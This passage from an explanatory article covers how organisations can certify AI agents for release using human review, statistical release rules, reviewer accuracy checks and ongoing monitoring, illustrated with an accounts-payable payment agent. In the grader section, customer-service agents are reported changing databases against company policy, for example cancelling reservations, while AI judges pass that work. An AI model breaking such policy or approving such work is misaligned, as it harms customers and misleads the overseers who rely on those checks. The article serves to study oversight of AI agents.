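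GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. The published results imply that it was right on about 84% of the held-out cases it handled without review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

Higher targets required much more review:

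| System | Reviewed at a 71% target | Reviewed at a 76% target | Reviewed at an 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1% | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.4% | 38.4% | 100% |

At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers were right only 90% of the time, and the agents did worse than that on the cases they kept, so no system could exceed 90%. Newer models may need less review, but all these targets are far below the accounts department's 99.8%.

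With a safety margin of 5 percentage points, 95% of the chosen rules qualified across a range of targets, compared with 46% without a margin. Even with the margin, GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%, although the estimate was 76.2%. The accounts department would have the same problem with its 99% threshold, at which it expects to misdirect 19 payments in 10,000 against a limit of 20. It would have to test about half a million invoices to show that the true rate is below the limit.

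### Testing many release rules together

A buyer who tests many agents is also more likely to see a bad one pass by luck. If 16 agents all miss the target and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes, assuming their results are independent. READY's confidence level applies to one agent and one target at a time.

Cho and Sun deal with this problem by testing all the candidate rules together. In their workflow, one model drafts an answer and a second model scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. The first model can then try again, up to ten attempts in all. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. Three possible scores and ten possible numbers of attempts make 30 rules. The method works as follows:

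1. The computer gives each pilot question one of the three scores at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches it or the attempts run out.
2. An expert grades the answer that reached the score.
3. For each rule, the computer calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit.
4. It approves the rules for which this is very unlikely. The cut-off is strict enough that the chance of approving any rule at or over the limit is at most 10%, even though 30 rules have a chance to pass.
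5. It chooses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, experts answer every question.

Testing many rules makes each one harder to approve. With a 5% error limit, a rule tested alone at 90% confidence needs 45 graded answers without an error. When the 30 rules are tested together, one that allows all ten attempts needs 88 such answers, unless the method has already approved other rules.

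Cho and Sun applied the method to questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5%. In place of the experts, they used an automated grader that they had corrected and checked against the reports. With 1,000 graded answers, the system released an average of 2.50% of its answers to new questions, and with 5,000 it released 24.17%. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

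With both 1,000 and 5,000 graded answers, the method approved only one rule, which required a perfect score and released 25% of answers. With 1,000, it approved this rule in 3 of 30 trials and sent every answer to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29 of 30 trials. The average shares released are therefore 3/30 and 29/30 of 25%, and the increase does not reflect any improvement in the AI. The error rate of 1.20% comes from 3 wrong answers among 250, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

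Simpler rules that didn't use expert grades worked badly. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores automated only 1.3% of the questions.

On 1,676 harder questions, the method did not approve any rule at the 5% limit in any of 30 trials, even with 800 graded answers. The rule that required a perfect score had an error rate of only 1.48% on the questions available for calibration. But it released only 18% of answers, so only a fraction of the 800 grades were useful for estimating its error rate. When Cho and Sun raised the limit to 10%, the method approved this rule in 22 of 30 trials.

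A good rule can therefore fail for lack of evidence. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this problem, because the number of expert grades needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit. If the gap halves, experts have to grade about four times as many answers. In a simulation, 600 grades were enough when the gap was 5 percentage points, but a gap of 1 point required 16,300.

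Both frameworks are related to conformal risk control, a statistical method which uses graded cases to set a threshold that keeps average errors below a chosen level. It normally requires errors to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter. Cho and Sun show that the error rate among released answers can rise instead, because a stricter threshold may change which attempt the system releases. They say the method closest to theirs is *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which tests each candidate rule statistically.

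### How many errors reviewers catch

READY's results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered that figure to 80%, the average share of cases that people had to review rose from 53% to 76%. No system could then meet a target above 77.5% without sending every case to a person.

The real figure may be even lower. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

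Reviewers' accuracy includes the correct answers they approve as well as the errors they catch. The published results imply that, of the 111 cases Sonnet 5 sent to people, it had already answered 61 correctly. If reviewers caught a third of the 50 errors and left the correct answers unchanged, about 70% of these cases would end up right. If they caught a quarter, the figure would be 66%. Sonnet 5 needs 67.7% to qualify at the 76% target, so it would pass only if reviewers caught the larger share. GPT-5.4 needs 80.5% and would fail either way. Clinicians who redid each audit from the beginning might catch far more errors, but that would take longer.

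Redoing the work is sometimes the only way to find a mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, notes that a lawyer can look up a case a draft cites, but nothing in the draft points to a case it leaves out. Similarly, a clerk who compares a payment with the invoice won't notice that the agent ignored a letter about a disputed delivery.

Reviewers may also get worse over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve a stream of requests stop paying close attention, tend to accept a system's suggestions even when it is wrong, and lose skills they no longer use. They recommend rotating reviewers and designing software that makes people stop and think at important points.

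A better agent could make reviewers less careful too. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked drafts more when it knew they contained more errors. The experiment doesn't directly show how people behave, but a clerk who hasn't seen a wrong payment for months has little reason to look hard for one.

The department can measure how often its clerks catch errors instead of assuming a rate. It could plant 100 wrong payments among the cases they review and block those payments from going out. If the clerks catch 80, the department can be 95% confident that they catch at least 72% of such errors. Chatrath and colleagues suggest using a lower bound like this when an organisation estimates its reviewers' success from data. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, because clerks will catch an obvious mistake more often than a convincing forgery.

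### Confidence that does not identify failures

Both frameworks use a score, either the agent's confidence or a second model's rating, to decide which cases go to a person. Even perfect reviewers can't correct mistakes in the cases that aren't sent to them.

In the clinical audits, a system's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answer was correct. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer from the same system, the correct answer had the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% by chance. More accurate systems were no better at giving their correct answers higher confidence. Chatrath and colleagues found that, in the half of cases where each system was most confident, no system was right more than 84% of the time.

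The systems also reported almost as much confidence in their least accurate type of answer as in their most accurate. They were right 86% of the time when they answered "yes", with an average confidence of 89%, but only 34% of the time when they called a case medically ambiguous, with an average confidence of 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels on the development cases, which left few thresholds to choose from.

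Chatrath and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that sent a person every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict, along with the least confident of the others. It did about as well, with people reviewing 49% of cases on average instead of 53%. The researchers had expected this rule to waste reviewers' time, and they warn that it works only as long as "missing data" and "ambiguous" verdicts remain less reliable than the others.

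The accounts department could similarly send every invoice with new bank details to a clerk, however confident the agent is, and use the agent's confidence to sort the rest.

### Graders that pass bad work

Expert grades are expensive, so companies often ask a language model to judge whether an agent did its work correctly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with airline and retail agents. A language model judging from the transcripts passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

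Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent had changed the database against the company's policy, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when it could read the full transcripts. A stronger model passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy as well, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

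A rule that compared whether the request should have led to a change with whether the agent made one caught all 11. Someone has to decide beforehand which requests should lead to a change, and the rule doesn't check whether the agent made the right change. The agents used GPT-4.1 models, so newer models may break fewer rules. But a judge that approves a polite conversation about a forbidden refund would make any agent look better than it is.

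The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations. A department could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Language models are also bad at noticing what is missing from a clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of fix, including rewording the instructions and having the judge vote several times. None made the judges reliable enough to use on individual notes.

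AI grades can still save experts some work if the department knows how often the grades are wrong. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) combines AI grades with human ones in a statistical test. The method needs an estimate of the AI grader's accuracy, which usually has to come from cases that people have also graded.

Even a perfect check of an agent's answer can miss defects in how the agent reached it. In the clinical audits, 22% of the runs contained a serious defect in procedure, sometimes even when the verdict was correct. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average share of cases that people had to review rose from 53% to 70%.

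### When the model or the work changes

A system stays qualified only while it and the kind of work it does remain the same. Cho and Sun's guarantee requires both models in the workflow to stay fixed. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any important change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases. If only the target changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing records.

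A customer may not know that the model has changed. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six agents that write simulated radiology records. The paper notes that OpenAI offered no dated version of one model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so the company could update it under the same name.

The error rate can also rise because the work changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent misdirects 2% of invoices with new bank details and 0.05% of the others. If 5% of invoices have new details, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. If bank mergers raise that share to 20%, the error rate becomes 0.44%, more than twice the limit.

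The department can reduce the damage by releasing the agent in stages. At first, clerks make every payment while the agent prepares the same payments, and the department compares the results. The department then lets the agent pay 500 small invoices a month. It expands the agent's work only after checking those payments against the limit and waiting long enough for suppliers to complain.

Staged release can't catch problems that appear later, so the department also needs to monitor the agent. READY does not include a method for this. A simple one is to check a random sample of the payments the agent made alone. Suppose the agent pays 6,000 invoices a month and a clerk checks 300 of them. This costs $1,200, while checking them all would cost $24,000. The department stops the agent if the clerk finds three or more misdirected payments in the sample.

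| True error rate | Chance of stopping the agent in a given month |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (at the limit) | 2% |
| 1% (five times the limit) | 58% |

An agent whose error rate has risen to 1% would run for nearly two months on average before the department stopped it, misdirecting about 60 payments a month. Stopping after two errors would catch this agent in 80% of months, but would also stop an agent exactly at the limit in 12% of months. A larger sample would distinguish the two agents more reliably but cost more to check.

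The sample has to include payments that the agent was confident about, or it will miss the errors that the agent doesn't recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows the benefit of such checks in a simulation. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. When people also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in cases without a flag, 25 to 27 reached it.

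*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which decisions an expert should review while the system is in use. The method's guarantees on the error rate don't require new cases to resemble old ones, so they could still hold if the work changes. They presumably depend on the experts judging the cases correctly.

### One limit for each severity class

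Both frameworks start from a limit that has already been chosen. Chatrath and colleagues use 76% to compare systems but do not argue that hospitals should accept wrong results in 24% of clinical audits. Cho and Sun set their limits at 5% and 10% without deriving them from the cost of a wrong financial answer.

The department also has to decide whether its limit covers all payments, as READY's target would, or only those the agent makes alone, as Cho and Sun's would. With the 99% threshold in the table above, the agent misdirects 0.07% of the payments it makes alone, but the agent and clerks together misdirect 0.19% of all payments. Suppliers care about the total, but a limit on the payments the agent makes alone is a better test of the agent, because careful work by clerks on the other payments can't offset its mistakes.

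READY's main target counts every failure equally, but organisations can add a limit on severe events or on Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst cases. Such a limit can be hard to test with few cases. Even if none of the 375 held-out audits had contained a severe error, that would only have shown that the rate of severe errors was below about 0.8%.

Eminovic and colleagues show how to measure severe errors separately. Before the main test, three radiologists agreed on the severity of the typical error in each of 48 invented cases. A high-severity error could have immediate consequences for a patient, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The researchers then tested the agents with different safeguards, which checked each action before it took effect.

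| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and an AI checker added | 13.2% |

About two-thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless, but the agents could revise them, and the share of tasks they completed correctly did not fall noticeably. Nearly half the runs contained a misleading document, so error rates in ordinary work may be lower. But a hospital with a 1% limit on high-severity errors would have to reject all these arrangements if its own cases gave similar results.

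The accounts department can test the agent separately for each severity class and release it only if it passes every test. The department doesn't need the stricter cut-off that Cho and Sun use for 30 rules. Their method has 30 chances to pass a bad rule, whereas an agent that exceeds one of the department's limits can be released only if it passes the test for that limit.

With a limit of 1% for late payments, an agent would need 299 released payments with none late to pass. With a limit of 0.2% for misdirected payments, it would need about 1,500 with none misdirected, but an agent that misdirects 0.07% of its payments would have only a 37% chance of passing that test. A test of 3,900 payments that allows up to three errors is just as hard for bad agents to pass and gives this agent a 74% chance.

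The department could never collect enough payments to test a limit of one lost payment in ten years. It can instead test whether the block on new accounts always stays in place until a clerk has telephoned the supplier.
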